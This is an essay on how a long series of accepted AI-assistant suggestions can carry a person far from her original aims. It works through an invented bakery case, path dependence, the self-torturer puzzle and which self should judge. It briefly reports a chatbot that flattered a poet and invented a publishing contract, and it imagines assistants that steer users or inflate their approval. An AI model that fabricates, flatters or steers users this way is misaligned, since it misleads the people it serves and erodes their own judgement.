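# Can a long chain of approved AI suggestions lead a person where they would not have wanted to go?

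## The question and the terms it needs

People use AI assistants, programs that converse in ordinary language, to plan businesses, write documents and think through decisions about work and family. Much of the help comes as suggestions. The assistant proposes a change, the person considers it and accepts or rejects it, and the next suggestion builds on whatever she accepted. After a long run of suggestions, she may end up somewhere she would have refused to go if asked at the start, even though she thought about and approved every step. Economists, ecologists and philosophers described this pattern in markets, land use and private life decades before AI assistants existed. The open questions about assistants are how often it happens, when the result is a loss and when it is learning, and what an assistant could do about it.

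### An invented case

In an invented case, a woman with $50,000 in savings wants to open a small bakery on her street. She pictures a counter, a bench by the window, bread she has baked herself, and no debt. She asks an AI assistant to help with the plan and accepts twelve of its suggestions over two years.

| Step | Suggestion | Her reason for accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buy a second oven | One oven could not fill the shelves before the morning rush, and a used one was going cheap |
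| 2 | Put up a website | Neighbours kept asking what was left before they walked over |
| 3 | Take advance orders on the website | She would know how much to bake and would throw less away |
| 4 | Sell wholesale to two cafés | The second oven stood cold after eight, and steady orders would cover the rent in slow weeks |
| 5 | Hire a part-time baker | She was getting up at three to fill the café orders |
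| 6 | Take on six more cafés | The new baker had spare hours, and the wage had to come from somewhere |
| 7 | Buy a van | The cafés wanted bread before seven, and couriers charged more than a van would cost |
| 8 | Offer home delivery | The van stood idle for most of the day |
| 9 | Borrow $120,000 for a larger oven and two more vans | She was turning orders away, and the extra profit would exceed the interest |
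| 10 | Open the shop at weekends only | The counter brought in a tenth of sales and took a third of the staff's hours |
| 11 | Give up the shop and rent a unit on an industrial estate | A weekend shop could not pay the rent, and the vans needed a loading bay |
| 12 | Deliver for other bakeries and wind down her own baking | Delivery earned more per hour than bread, and the loan repayments fell due every month |

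She now owns a delivery firm with three vans, a large debt and no shop. None of her reasons is silly. The van makes sense once she has eight cafés, and home delivery makes sense once she has a van. A friend who read the whole table would struggle to find the row where she should have said no.

Her *baseline* is the set of aims, values and plans she had before the first suggestion. *Drift* is the accumulated distance from that baseline. The term is neutral, since a person who gives up a bad plan also drifts. *Stepwise endorsement* means that she approves each step, on reflection, when the assistant offers it. *Endpoint endorsement* means that she approves the final result as a whole. We have to specify whether her earlier or later self is judging, because she might have refused the delivery firm before step 1 but be glad to have it after step 12.

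Let $s_0$ be the baseline and $s_{12}$ the delivery firm. Stepwise endorsement consists of twelve judgements, $s_0$ against $s_1$, then $s_1$ against $s_2$, and so on, each made by the woman as she is at that moment. None of the twelve is a comparison of $s_{12}$ with $s_0$, and nothing in the way she works with the assistant requires anyone to make one.

If someone does ask her and she says she is content, two different stories could explain her answer. The approvals, their order and her stated reasons are the same in both. In one, she had pictured a shop because shops were the only food businesses she had seen up close, and the café rounds taught her that she much preferred routes and a team to standing at a counter. In the other, she had wanted a place where neighbours would sit down, but that aim had no price, so it never entered any of the twelve decisions. By step 10 she was valuing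 the counter by its share of sales, a measure she would have found absurd two years earlier.

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit retold a similar anecdote. A man hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He went ahead, became boring just as he had foreseen, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit answered the question of whether he had chosen rightly with more questions: "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?" Philosophers disagree about whose judgement should count, and a record of approvals cannot settle that disagreement.

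### Path dependence

The bakery is also a case of *path dependence*, meaning that where a process ends depends on the order or choice of its early steps, and not only on which options were available. If the assistant had suggested a coffee machine and three tables at step 4, and wholesale orders a year later, the same ideas might have produced a crowded café.

The term "path dependence" comes from economics. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) applied it to any sequence in which remote events, including accidents, strongly influence the outcome. His example was the keyboard. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his early typewriter to stop the typebars from jamming, and mechanics at Remington more or less finished the layout in 1873. Better machines later removed the jamming problem, but by then the inventors of touch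 typing had fitted it to Remington's keys. David gave three reasons why QWERTY lasted. First, typists' skills had to match their machines. Second, each new QWERTY typist made a QWERTY machine more worth buying, and each new machine made the skill more worth learning. Third, retraining a typist had become expensive while changing a machine's keys had become cheap, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

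The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled the general case, in which each technology improves as more people adopt it, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Chance events can commit an economy to a path that need not be efficient. David illustrated the mathematics with an urn from which someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. In versions where a colour's lead increases its advantage without limit, one colour's share tends to 100 percent with probability one, but nobody can predict which colour. Arthur's earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), shows what matters most here, that the overall outcome can be inefficient even when every individual choice is rational.

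A path-dependent outcome can be a bad one, but it need not be. In *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), David argued that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail. Whether QWERTY was ever the worse keyboard is still disputed. The order of the baker's steps explains why she owns vans, but it doesn't settle whether she should mind owning them.

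### Two older descriptions of the pattern

In the 1950s the passenger train was the only reliable way to reach Ithaca, New York, in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people took a car, a bus or a plane when they could. The line closed in May 1959, to their dismay. The economist Alfred Kahn called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay, which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes at length. Each traveller decided about a single trip, while the railway had to add up the trips and decide about the whole line. If a hundred consumers each choose x, the market delivers a hundred times x, but those hundred people would not necessarily have voted for the total. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts in which" the consumer "exercises his sovereignty". As a test, he proposed asking each resident how much she would have pledged a year in prepaid tickets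 to keep the train, and comparing that with what she actually spent on fares.

The ecologist William Odum (1982) extended the idea to land in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshes. Owners and officials converted hundreds of small tracts, and these small decisions added up to a large one, though nobody had planned it or asked whether so much marsh should be converted.

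Odum and Kahn both assumed that people would have rejected the combined result. Odum thought the public would "probably" have backed preservation but cited no poll, and Kahn tried his pledge test only on himself. Their assumption is plausible, but it needs data more than any other part of the argument. The same is true when one person and an assistant make the chain of decisions.

The comparison with the bakery is only partial. No single traveller could have saved the Ithaca train by buying one more ticket, so each was right to ignore the effect of her own trip. The baker took every step herself and could have considered their combined effect. But like the travellers, she considered only a narrow question, asking twelve times whether the next step was worth taking and never whether she wanted a delivery firm.

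Ullmann-Margalit came closer to the case of a single person in *Opting*, an essay of 1984/85 that preceded *Big Decisions*. A person who opts chooses between alternatives that will change her beliefs and desires, and she cannot go back. She knows both of these things, and afterwards she compares her life with the one she turned down. If she does not know that the choice is big, she is *drifting* instead. She knows that she is making decisions, but sees only in retrospect that a series of small steps fixed the shape of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cited the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who in 1977 described people who gradually became committed to a career or a marriage without ever definitely deciding on it. She suspected self-deception in some of these cases, where an informed onlooker would have seen what was coming.

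Her drifting is a failure of awareness, whereas drift as defined above is a distance, and the baker could have covered all of it knowingly.

Ullmann-Margalit also recommended small steps. A person who faces a frightening choice can often break it into several reversible ones, such as living together before marrying, or teaching abroad for a term before accepting a professorship there. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* still lists this strategy, which it calls "testing the waters", for decisions that are hard to reverse. So the size of the steps cannot be what separates drifting from prudence. Whether the person can still go back and whether she knows what she is testing seem to matter more. The baker could have sold the second oven and taken down the website at little cost, but after the loan at step 9 going back was harder. Ullmann-Margalit also mentioned,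 almost in passing, that someone who has tried the new life in stages will probably no longer see the final decision as a big one. That may mean that the trial gave her the knowledge she lacked, or that it has already changed her.

Ji (2026) applied these ideas to AI in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, claiming that AI systems can leave the outward signs of choice in place while weakening a person's ability to form, test and revise her picture of the future. Ji described AI-mediated drift as what happens when rankings, recommendations, institutional momentum or a lack of visible alternatives move people along a path in a way that still looks voluntary. Ji also adopted the distinction between how a person enters a life and how good that life turns out to be, since she may be satisfied with a life she drifted into or suffer in one she deliberately chose. Ji proposed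 that AI systems should make clear what prediction cannot settle, fit their guidance to the person's actual circumstances, and help to restore alternatives that their guidance closed off.

Ji opens with a real case. A security guard in Guangdong, China, showed his poems to a chatbot. Over several months its praise turned into an offer of publication, with a 100,000-yuan advance, a 30 percent royalty and a place in his town to meet an agent. The chatbot had made it all up. The guard printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. The case is weak evidence about approved steps, because he acted on false information, and learning the truth about the contract would probably have stopped him. The baker's case is harder because her assistant told her nothing false. Ji's argument is conceptual and presents no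 measurements. Ji also treats "converting", the third of Ullmann-Margalit's categories, as coercion, whereas in her account the convert simply feels that there is no other way.

### What may be different about an assistant

Friends, salesmen and consultants have always led people along gradually. Steps that a person approves can add up to a result they don't want because their standards change, differences go unnoticed, their preferences are circular, or alternatives are lost. All of these can happen without a computer. Four features of an AI assistant might make the pattern more common or carry people further, but these effects are hypotheses.

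An assistant proposes options as well as answering questions. It suggested vans to the baker, for example, who never asked about them. If such suggestions affect where people end up, their results should depend on which options the assistant happened to raise, even when people were free to raise others themselves.

An AI assistant is also always available. A consultant who comes on Tuesdays leaves the baker six days to talk to her sister or sit on the bench by the window. With an assistant that replies at midnight, she has such gaps only if she makes them. If these gaps matter, suggestions made in quick succession should take people further than the same suggestions spread over weeks.

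The third feature is that an assistant builds on what the person has accepted. In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) proposed that each reply rests on guesses about what the user wants and stays in the conversation, where later replies draw on it, so the user's latest message gradually counts for less. The user may notice only that the assistant has become more useful and seems to understand her better. In Yao's imagined example, a tired user repeatedly says she does not want to write a report, and the assistant treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. Yao offered no data, and "alignment drift" in the paper means a change in the system's replies, which may or may not come with a change in the person's aims. Building on earlier conversation could even help the person who accepted the twelve suggestions, because the transcript also includes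 the bench and her wish to avoid debt, and an assistant could return to those as easily as to the vans.

Finally, an assistant reduces the effort each step takes. When a website takes three weekends to build, the effort prompts a person to ask whether the site is worth having, and an assistant that builds it in minutes removes that prompt. But it can draft a rival plan just as quickly, so the saved effort might lead a person to consider more options instead of hurrying her along. The assistant can also cut the work of applying for a loan to almost nothing, but the repayments stay the same. If reducing effort does harm, the harm should therefore be greatest where a step is easy to take and hard to undo.

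## How approved steps can add up to an unwanted result

### The argument that it cannot happen

A chain of approved steps will always leave the baker with an outcome she prefers to her starting point if three conditions hold. First, a single ranking of outcomes must govern all her choices, from the second oven to the delivery firm. Second, she must judge each step correctly, so that whatever she accepts ranks higher than what she had before. Third, the ranking must be *transitive*, meaning that if she prefers x to y and y to z, she also prefers x to z.

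Here $a \succ b$ means that she ranks $a$ above $b$. When she accepts the second oven, $s_1 \succ s_0$. When she accepts the website, $s_2 \succ s_1$, and transitivity gives $s_2 \succ s_0$. The same holds for every later step, because $s_{k+1} \succ s_k$ and $s_k \succ s_0$ together give $s_{k+1} \succ s_0$. After twelve steps $s_{12} \succ s_0$, so under these conditions she ranks the delivery firm above the corner bakery, even though she never compared the two.

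If she would nevertheless have refused the delivery firm at the start, one of the conditions must have failed. One possibility is a *changed standard*, where no single ranking held throughout. Accepting a step may alter the values or the reference point by which she judges the next one. Then $s_1$ beats $s_0$ by one standard and $s_2$ beats $s_1$ by another, but it doesn't follow that $s_2$ beats $s_0$ by either. Another is an *unnoticed difference*, where her ranking stayed fixed but she misjudged some steps because each loss was too small to notice, although the total was large. The third is a *cyclic preference*, where she judged every step correctly by a fixed ranking that was not transitive, and she preferred each option to the one before but preferred the first to the last.

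*Lost alternatives* are different because the proof still holds, but it shows only that the end ranks above the start. A step can be a real improvement and still close off a path to something better, leaving the person worse off than she would have been on that path.

| Route | What fails | Earlier self, comparing end with start | Later self, comparing end with start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed standard | One ranking throughout | Prefers the start | Prefers the end |
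| Unnoticed difference | Correct judgement of each step | Prefers the start | Prefers the start |
| Cyclic preference | Transitivity | Prefers the start | Prefers the start |
| Lost alternatives | Nothing in the proof, but a better path has gone | Prefers the end | Prefers the end |

Real cases can involve more than one of these routes, and these answers don't show whether the person failed to notice a difference or has a cyclic preference. To find out, someone would have to point out the conflict to her and see whether she takes back one of her judgements or stands by them all.

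### A numerical model

Let each accepted step bring a benefit of 1, and let being $n$ steps from the baseline cost $n^2/10$. Measured from the baseline, the net value after $n$ steps is

$$V(n) = n - \frac{n^2}{10}.$$

The person's net gain peaks at 2.5 after five steps. The fifth step adds 0.1 and the sixth takes 0.1 away. Her net gain falls to zero by the tenth step and to −20 by the twentieth.

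Now suppose she measures each step only from the last state she approved. The distance is then always one step, which gives a benefit of 1 and a loss of $1^2/10 = 0.1$. She sees a net gain of 0.9 every time and never finds a reason to stop.

| Steps | Total benefit | Cost from the baseline | Net value from the baseline | Her own running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
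| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 20 | 20 | 40 | −20 | 18 |

The last two columns fit two of the routes equally well. If she still cares about her distance from the baseline but has failed to add it up, the 18 is an error and this is a case of unnoticed difference. If each approval has moved the point she measures from, 18 is correct by her present standard and −20 is correct by her old one.

This result depends on the cost being squared. Twenty separate steps seem to cost 2 in total, while one leap of the same length costs 40. If the cost were proportional to distance, at 0.1 a step, both ways of measuring would give the same answer. If any departure from the baseline instead had a single fixed cost of 3, a person who expected to incur it again at every step would never take the first one, even though taking all twenty would have left her 17 better off. So judging step by step leads people too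 far only where small departures have disproportionately low costs. That seems right for some aims. A bakery can sell a twentieth of its bread to cafés and still be a neighbourhood shop, but not nineteen twentieths. It seems less true of debt, where each borrowed dollar costs about as much as the last, at least until the lender starts to doubt repayment.

### Changed standard: Gandhi and the pills

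In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) imagines Gandhi being offered $1 million to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because, as a pacifist, he does not want the deaths that would follow. He is then offered $1 million to take a pill that lowers his reluctance to kill by 1 percent. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could use the money to save lives through charity. He then gets the same offer again and again.

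The original Gandhi might carefully decide to take five pills and stop, since 95 percent may be the lowest level at which he can trust himself to keep pursuing his ideals. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill is already at 95 percent and cares a little less about pacifism. If every version of him is comfortable with a successor 5 percent more murderous than himself, the second version goes down to 90 percent, the next to 85, and the series ends with a killer.

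The numerical model reproduces this pattern. Count the $1 million for each pill as a benefit of 1, and let the harm from losing pacifism after $n$ pills be $n^2/10$. The original Gandhi then does best by taking exactly five pills. After the fifth, the new Gandhi treats his own state as the baseline, faces the same curve and again does best by taking five more. Foresight alone does not protect him, because each Gandhi plans a sensible place to stop and the next one ignores the plan. Alexander points out that refusing the first pill seems wrong too, because Gandhi would turn down a million dollars to avoid a very small loss of pacifism. Alexander suggests that Gandhi set a limit in advance and bind himself to keep it.

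How far Gandhi falls depends on the assumption that his tolerance for further change never shrinks. If each version of him accepted only half as much further change as the one before, the losses would be 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., which never adds up to more than 10, so he would level off at about 90 percent. Drift can therefore be unlimited when a person's standard changes along the way, but it doesn't have to be, and experiments are needed to find out how large each shift is in real people.

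Standards can also change and then change back. In Alexander's second example, he plans to stop playing a computer game at midnight. When midnight comes, ten more minutes of play matter a great deal to him and ten minutes of sleep hardly matter at all. He feels the same at ten past, and he is still playing at sunrise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but, each time the chance arrives, prefers one more small indulgence. These people come to regret what they did because the standard by which they preferred each step does not last. Gandhi has no such regret at the end of his series, so asking him whether he is content would not reveal that anything had gone wrong.

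### Unnoticed difference: the self-torturer

Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) gave philosophers the standard case of steps too small to feel. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week, he may try any settings he likes before the dial returns to where it was. He may then stay there or advance by one setting, but he may never go back. Each advance pays him $10,000.

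The self-torturer cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next, so every week he appears to have a good reason to take the money. At the top of the dial he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly give it up to return to 0. Quinn thought that most people are like the self-torturer in some way, since they like to eat and also care how they look. In *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015), Stephen White treats the puzzle as an example of a common kind of situation, in which each act does insubstantial harm but repeating it does a great deal.

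Philosophers disagree about whether the self-torturer makes a mistake at any particular setting. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, argue that he does. In their version, Alice wears the device and writes down how each setting feels, using terms such as "no discomfort" and "mild pain". If she felt nothing at 0 and every setting felt exactly like the one before it, she would feel nothing at 1,000. But at 1,000 she is in agony, so at least one step must change how she feels, however finely the maker divides the dial. This holds even if her ability to tell settings apart is limited, just as a meter that registers only whole kilovolts still switches from 0 to 1 at some point as the voltage rises.

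The change may show up only in her records. At setting 10, for example, she might report no discomfort 82 percent of the time and slight discomfort 18 percent of the time, and at setting 11 the figures might be 81 and 19. She may notice nothing when she compares the two settings directly, perhaps because her memory of the earlier one blends into what she feels now. She should ask whether feeling slight discomfort an extra 1 percent of the time, for the rest of her life, is worth $10,000.

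This argument does not resolve a revised version of the puzzle, in which Alice grants that some steps hurt slightly more but says that a slight increase in pain is never worth turning down $10,000 to avoid. Voorhoeve and Binmore identify a shortcut in this reasoning, which the psychologist Amos Tversky and the economist Ariel Rubinstein had studied earlier. When two options are similar in one respect and clearly different in another, people ignore the similar respect and decide by the different one. Alice finds the two levels of pain similar and the amounts of money different, so she decides by the money without asking what the extra pain is worth. She does this in each of a thousand choices, and takes the pain into account only when she compares the last setting with the first.

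People probably use the shortcut because it saves effort and usually works well. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest avoiding it by comparing each setting with 0 instead of with its neighbour. Alice might need to be paid $60,000 to go from setting 11 back to 0, while she would pay up to $50,000 to avoid moving from 0 to setting 749. Setting 11 is then the better of the two. Because this method gives every setting a single number, it cannot produce a circle. The baker could apply it by judging the full move from her baseline to the present as if it were one proposal, which would be a *whole-distance check*.

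### Whether any single step is the mistake

Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reject the search for a faulty step. They doubt that Alice's records capture what she cares about, which may simply be how she feels now. In their main argument, each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing cancer. If that chance were one in 100,000 (an invented figure), 100,000 cigarettes would bring the risk to about 63 percent. But every cigarette offers the same pleasure for the same risk, so the trade-off never gets worse. By the ordinary theory of rational choice, a person with steady preferences should then smoke every cigarette or none. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this absurd, because someone who smokes a few and then quits to protect her health seems rational.

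They also set a condition that any solution should meet. Barry has a bad back, and his pain is as severe as it would be at the setting where a sensible self-torturer would stop. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows there will be no second offer. Surely it is reasonable for him to accept, but the self-torturer may reasonably refuse the same trade when in the same pain. A good theory has to allow both, so it cannot judge a step only by the pain it adds and the money it brings.

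They explain this by arguing that most human aims are *vague projects*, whose success depends on a pattern of action over time, not on any single moment. A person writing a book could always read one more newspaper article and still finish, but if she always does so, she will never finish the book. The pattern can therefore be irrational even though no single action in it is. Such a project requires her to do enough work overall, and it permits her to put the project first even when something else looks better at that moment. Living a life relatively free of pain is also a vague project, and it permits the self-torturer to stop at any of a range of acceptable settings.

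Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, sets out the orthodox answer. If the self-torturer's money and pain together have some definite value $V(n)$ to him at each setting, then

$$V(1000) - V(0) = \sum_{n=0}^{999} \left[ V(n+1) - V(n) \right].$$

The left side is negative, so at least one term on the right must be negative, and at that setting the next $10,000 is not worth the added pain. If each unit of pain is equally bad and each further $10,000 is worth a little less than the one before, the total value rises to a peak and then falls, as in the numerical model. Economists reason the same way about the best level of pollution and do not regard it as a paradox.

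However, Budolfson notes a case that challenges this answer. A technician sets the dial exactly at the peak, tells the self-torturer so, and offers him one more step. The self-torturer knows the step will leave him very slightly worse off, yet taking $10,000 for extra pain he cannot feel still looks reasonable. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou, whose book *Choosing Well* Budolfson is discussing, accepts that a rational person might prefer each next setting for ever. She adds that outcomes also fall into broad categories, from fantastic to terrible, and that it is irrational for him to end in a low category when a high one is available.

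On the orthodox view, one of the twelve suggestions in the baker's table is a mistake, perhaps a tiny one, and a friend could find it with better measurement. On Tenenbaum and Raffman's view, there may be no such mistake, and the baker was entitled to refuse the van for the sake of the shop even though the van was a good buy. The smoking case makes their view hard to dismiss, since some harms do build up in identical increments. Neither view supports judging each step only by comparing it with the one before.

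Finding the peak is harder than proving that it exists. Budolfson points out that a self-torturer at setting 0 has never lived with the pain or the wealth, so he cannot tell whether the best place to stop is 15 or 150. He learns as he goes, but by the time he is sure he has reached the best region, he may have passed most of it. The baker also could not have known how eight cafés would affect her mornings until she had that many.

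Memory also affects whether we can call the person irrational. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets each earlier stage, blames his pain on an accident and has no reason to expect another offer. He ends in the same agony, but it is hard to call him irrational. A baker who has lost track of the earlier suggestions is in a similar position, but if she keeps the list on her wall, she is in the position of Quinn's original self-torturer.

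### Cyclic preference and the money pump

The shortcut that misleads Alice can also make a person's preferences among three ordinary options run in a circle. Voorhoeve and Binmore adapt an example from Tversky in which an employer scores job applicants for intelligence and experience. The first applicant scores 2 for intelligence and 6 for experience, the second 3 and 4, and the third 4 and 2. The employer ignores one-point differences and, when two applicants differ by more than one point on both scores, prefers the more intelligent one.

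The first and second applicants look equally intelligent, so the employer prefers the first for his experience. For the same reason, she prefers the second to the third. But the third is two points more intelligent than the first, a gap large enough to matter to her, so she prefers the third to the first. If she began with the third applicant, she could swap him for the second, then the first, and then the third again. She would approve every swap and end up with the applicant she started with.

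A person whose preferences run in a circle ends up worse off if she loses something with every exchange. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this argument, known as the *money pump*, to Donald Davidson, J. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes in 1955. Suppose Alex has $100 and a computer of type C. He prefers B to C, A to B and C to A, each by enough to pay a dollar for the swap. After three trades he again has a computer of type C, but only $97. In later versions of the argument, even a trader who correctly foresees every offer can lose money this way. The loss can also happen without a swindler, as when a baker spends her weekends redesigning her menu and keeps returning to earlier versions.

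Tversky repeatedly induced such circular preferences in experiments by offering a series of options that differed very little in the most important respect. When he told his subjects what they had done, they typically saw themselves as "having made a mistake somewhere". That reaction suggests that many apparent circles arise because people overlook a difference, and that they disown the choices once they notice it. But Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that a person who knows about the circle may still feel drawn to make the same choices again.

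### Lost alternatives

Suppose the baker has two suggestions to choose from at step 4. Wholesale orders would improve her position by 2 and lead, after further steps, to a delivery firm worth 3 more than the bakery she started with. A coffee machine and three tables would improve it by only 1, but would lead to a café worth 8 more than the bakery. She picks the larger immediate gain, and once she has signed the loan and given up the lease on the shop, she can no longer open the café. Every step raised the value of what she had, but she ends up with a business worth 5 less than the café would have been. Arthur modelled this kind of path dependence.

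A whole-distance check would not catch this loss, because the delivery firm is better than the original bakery, and both her earlier and later selves could say so. She would need to compare the firm with a café that never existed, and nobody can observe what that café would have been worth. This is also why lost alternatives are the hardest of the four to demonstrate in practice.

A person can approve steps that take away their power to stop later ones. Alexander imagines a country where 49 percent of people are atheists hostile to religion and fifty-one small faiths have 1 percent each. A Zoroastrian who dislikes the Taoists goes along with a ban on them, and then with bans on the Sikhs and the Jains. The remaining faiths now have only 48 percent between them, so the Zoroastrian, who approved all three bans, can't stop the atheists from banning Zoroastrians next. The baker's loan has a similar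 effect on a smaller scale.

A related problem arises when people approve a suggestion only because they cannot see that it is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells a case from the philosopher John Broome, in which God commands Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac on a mountain. If obeying God and saving a son are too different to weigh against each other, Abraham can reasonably set out and then, at the foot of the mountain, just as reasonably turn back. But by then he has badly damaged Isaac's trust in him, so turning back is definitely worse than never having left home. A series of approved suggestions can end the same way. Even if each option is not worse than the one before it, the last can be worse than the first, which could not happen if each were better than the one before.

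### How the order of questions can settle the verdict

Christian List showed in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004) that steps in an argument can be path-dependent, like the changes to a life or a business discussed so far. List's decision-maker starts with a leaning on each of several linked propositions, which is the answer she would give if she considered that proposition alone. She then considers them one at a time. If what she has already accepted logically settles the next proposition, she follows the logic, even if it goes against her leaning. Otherwise she follows her leaning. List calls this rule *priority to the past*.

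The baker leans towards thinking that her bakery should support two people. She also leans towards thinking that if it should, then it should sell beyond its own street, since people on one street buy only so much bread. But she leans against selling beyond the street, because she wanted a neighbourhood shop. Each leaning is reasonable, but the three cannot all be right, so she has to give up whichever she considers last.

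| Considered last | What she has already accepted | Where she ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Not q | p, and if p then q | She accepts q and sells across the city |
| p | Not q, and if p then q | She gives up p and runs the shop alone |
| If p then q | p, and not q | She denies the link and expects one street to support two people |

Two of the six possible orders lead to each result. Her leanings are the same and her logic is valid in all six. An assistant that asked first about her income and then about the size of the street would lead her to wholesale, while one that began with the kind of shop she wanted would not. List therefore warns that whoever sets the agenda can influence the outcome without changing anyone's views.

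The reversal depends on the conflict among her starting views. List proved that an agent can reach opposite verdicts on a proposition by considering propositions in different orders if, and only if, one consistent group of her leanings implies the proposition and another implies its negation. Taking up the first group first commits her to the proposition, and taking up the second first commits her against it. If all her leanings could be true together, everything she accepts in any order is either one of those leanings or follows from them, so no two orders can contradict each other. Order can still make a milder difference if her views have gaps. If she had had no leaning about q, some orders would have committed her to it and others would have left the matter open.

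The rule of priority to the past is an assumption, and List considers it most plausible where reversing an earlier decision would be difficult or would damage the agent's credibility. A baker who is only thinking aloud can withdraw p, but doing so is much harder once she has hired someone because she accepted p.

Groups can also reach an unwanted result this way, even when every member is consistent. In the 2002 working paper version of the model, List describes a government of three people who all oppose a tax rise. They also agree that raising spending on education, health and defence together would require one. Each spending increase has the support of two of the three. If they vote on taxes first, they rule out the rise and later have to drop one of the increases. If they vote on spending first, they approve all three increases and commit themselves to a tax rise they all oppose.

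List left open the empirical question of how common the inconsistency is among individuals. There is reason to expect a good deal of it, since twenty yes-or-no opinions can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and nobody planning a business checks which of those combinations are logically possible. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the same model to explain framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes what people choose. They suggest that different wordings bring the relevant considerations to mind in different orders. If they are right, hidden inconsistency is at least as widespread as the framing effects it produces, though this is inferred from a model, not measured. Experiments that vary the order of questions test the idea more directly, but even there a changed answer could come from forgetting or fatigue rather than from a conflict among the person's initial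 beliefs.

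## Which self decides whether the person went astray

A changed standard is the only one of the four routes to an unwanted result that makes the baker's earlier and later selves disagree. She once wanted a shop and would have refused the delivery firm she now owns, but today she would refuse the shop, and each refusal is right by her values at the time. Anyone who says she went astray has to say whether they are judging by the values of her earlier self, her later self or an imagined self who knows everything relevant. One could also set aside all three verdicts and ask whether the process that changed her was legitimate.

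### The earlier self and the case for change

The earlier self has an advantage as judge because the AI's suggestions had not yet shaped her. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who expects to inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. His wife may well think that she owes her loyalty to the young man, who is no longer there to release her from the promise.

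*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI assistant in a similar position. Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant always follows the first instruction, Alice can never change her mind, whatever she learns, but if it always follows the latest one, the first instruction was worthless.

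The earlier self may also not understand what she is judging. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses a person who could become a vampire. Her vampire friends all love it, but she cannot know what it would be like for her, and becoming one would change what she cares about. Paul thinks that having a first child can be similar in both respects. Someone who refuses is comparing a life she knows with one she can't imagine. Paul suggests that, instead of comparing them, she ask whether she wants to discover what her new preferences would be.

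A rule that always protected the baseline would forbid education meant to change what students want. A fourteen-year-old who finds poetry dull might reject a future in which she reads it every evening, but her teachers hope she will come to enjoy it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives other examples of people deliberately shaping what others want, including Aristotle's account of moral training and public health work on smoking.

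People also try to change their own values. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes a student who takes a music class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student cannot yet give a music lover's reasons for listening. Callard says the student acts on a *proleptic* reason, meaning that she partly grasps a value and expects to grasp it better later. Callard also doubts that people usually acquire values in one big decision. They do it through a long series of efforts, which makes small steps as typical of learning as of drift.

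The student already regards her present taste as inadequate, so her earlier self defers to the later one. The baker never thought of her wish for a shop that way. This difference is useful but can't settle every case. A recruit to a cult may also regard his values as inadequate and work hard to replace them. People also learn things they never set out to learn, as the baker may have done on her café rounds.

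### The later self and cheap approval

The later self has lived the life in question, so she is not ignorant in the way that worried Paul. But her approval means little if she would have approved of any outcome. Suppose two years in a crowded café would have made the baker love noise and regulars. She would then approve of running the café, just as she now approves of running the firm, so her later self would favour whichever had happened.

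Bykvist describes the reverse problem in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. A person knows that if she marries she will prefer being single, and that if she stays single she will prefer being married, so her later self will object to either choice. Bykvist proposes comparing how she would feel about marriage while married with how she would feel about single life while single. This can break the tie in both cases, but it also favours any process that makes people more enthusiastic, however it does so. For example, an assistant that praised the baker's vans every morning would do better by this measure than one that asked about the bench.

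The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) describes a problem with *self-ratification*, in which a process of change produces a person who approves of that process. Someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you believe that the brainwashing had enlightened you. Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification is "too cheap", meaning that so many processes can pass this test that passing it proves almost nothing. Failing it tells us more, because if the baker hates her firm after two years of adapting to it, she does so despite the pressure to approve.

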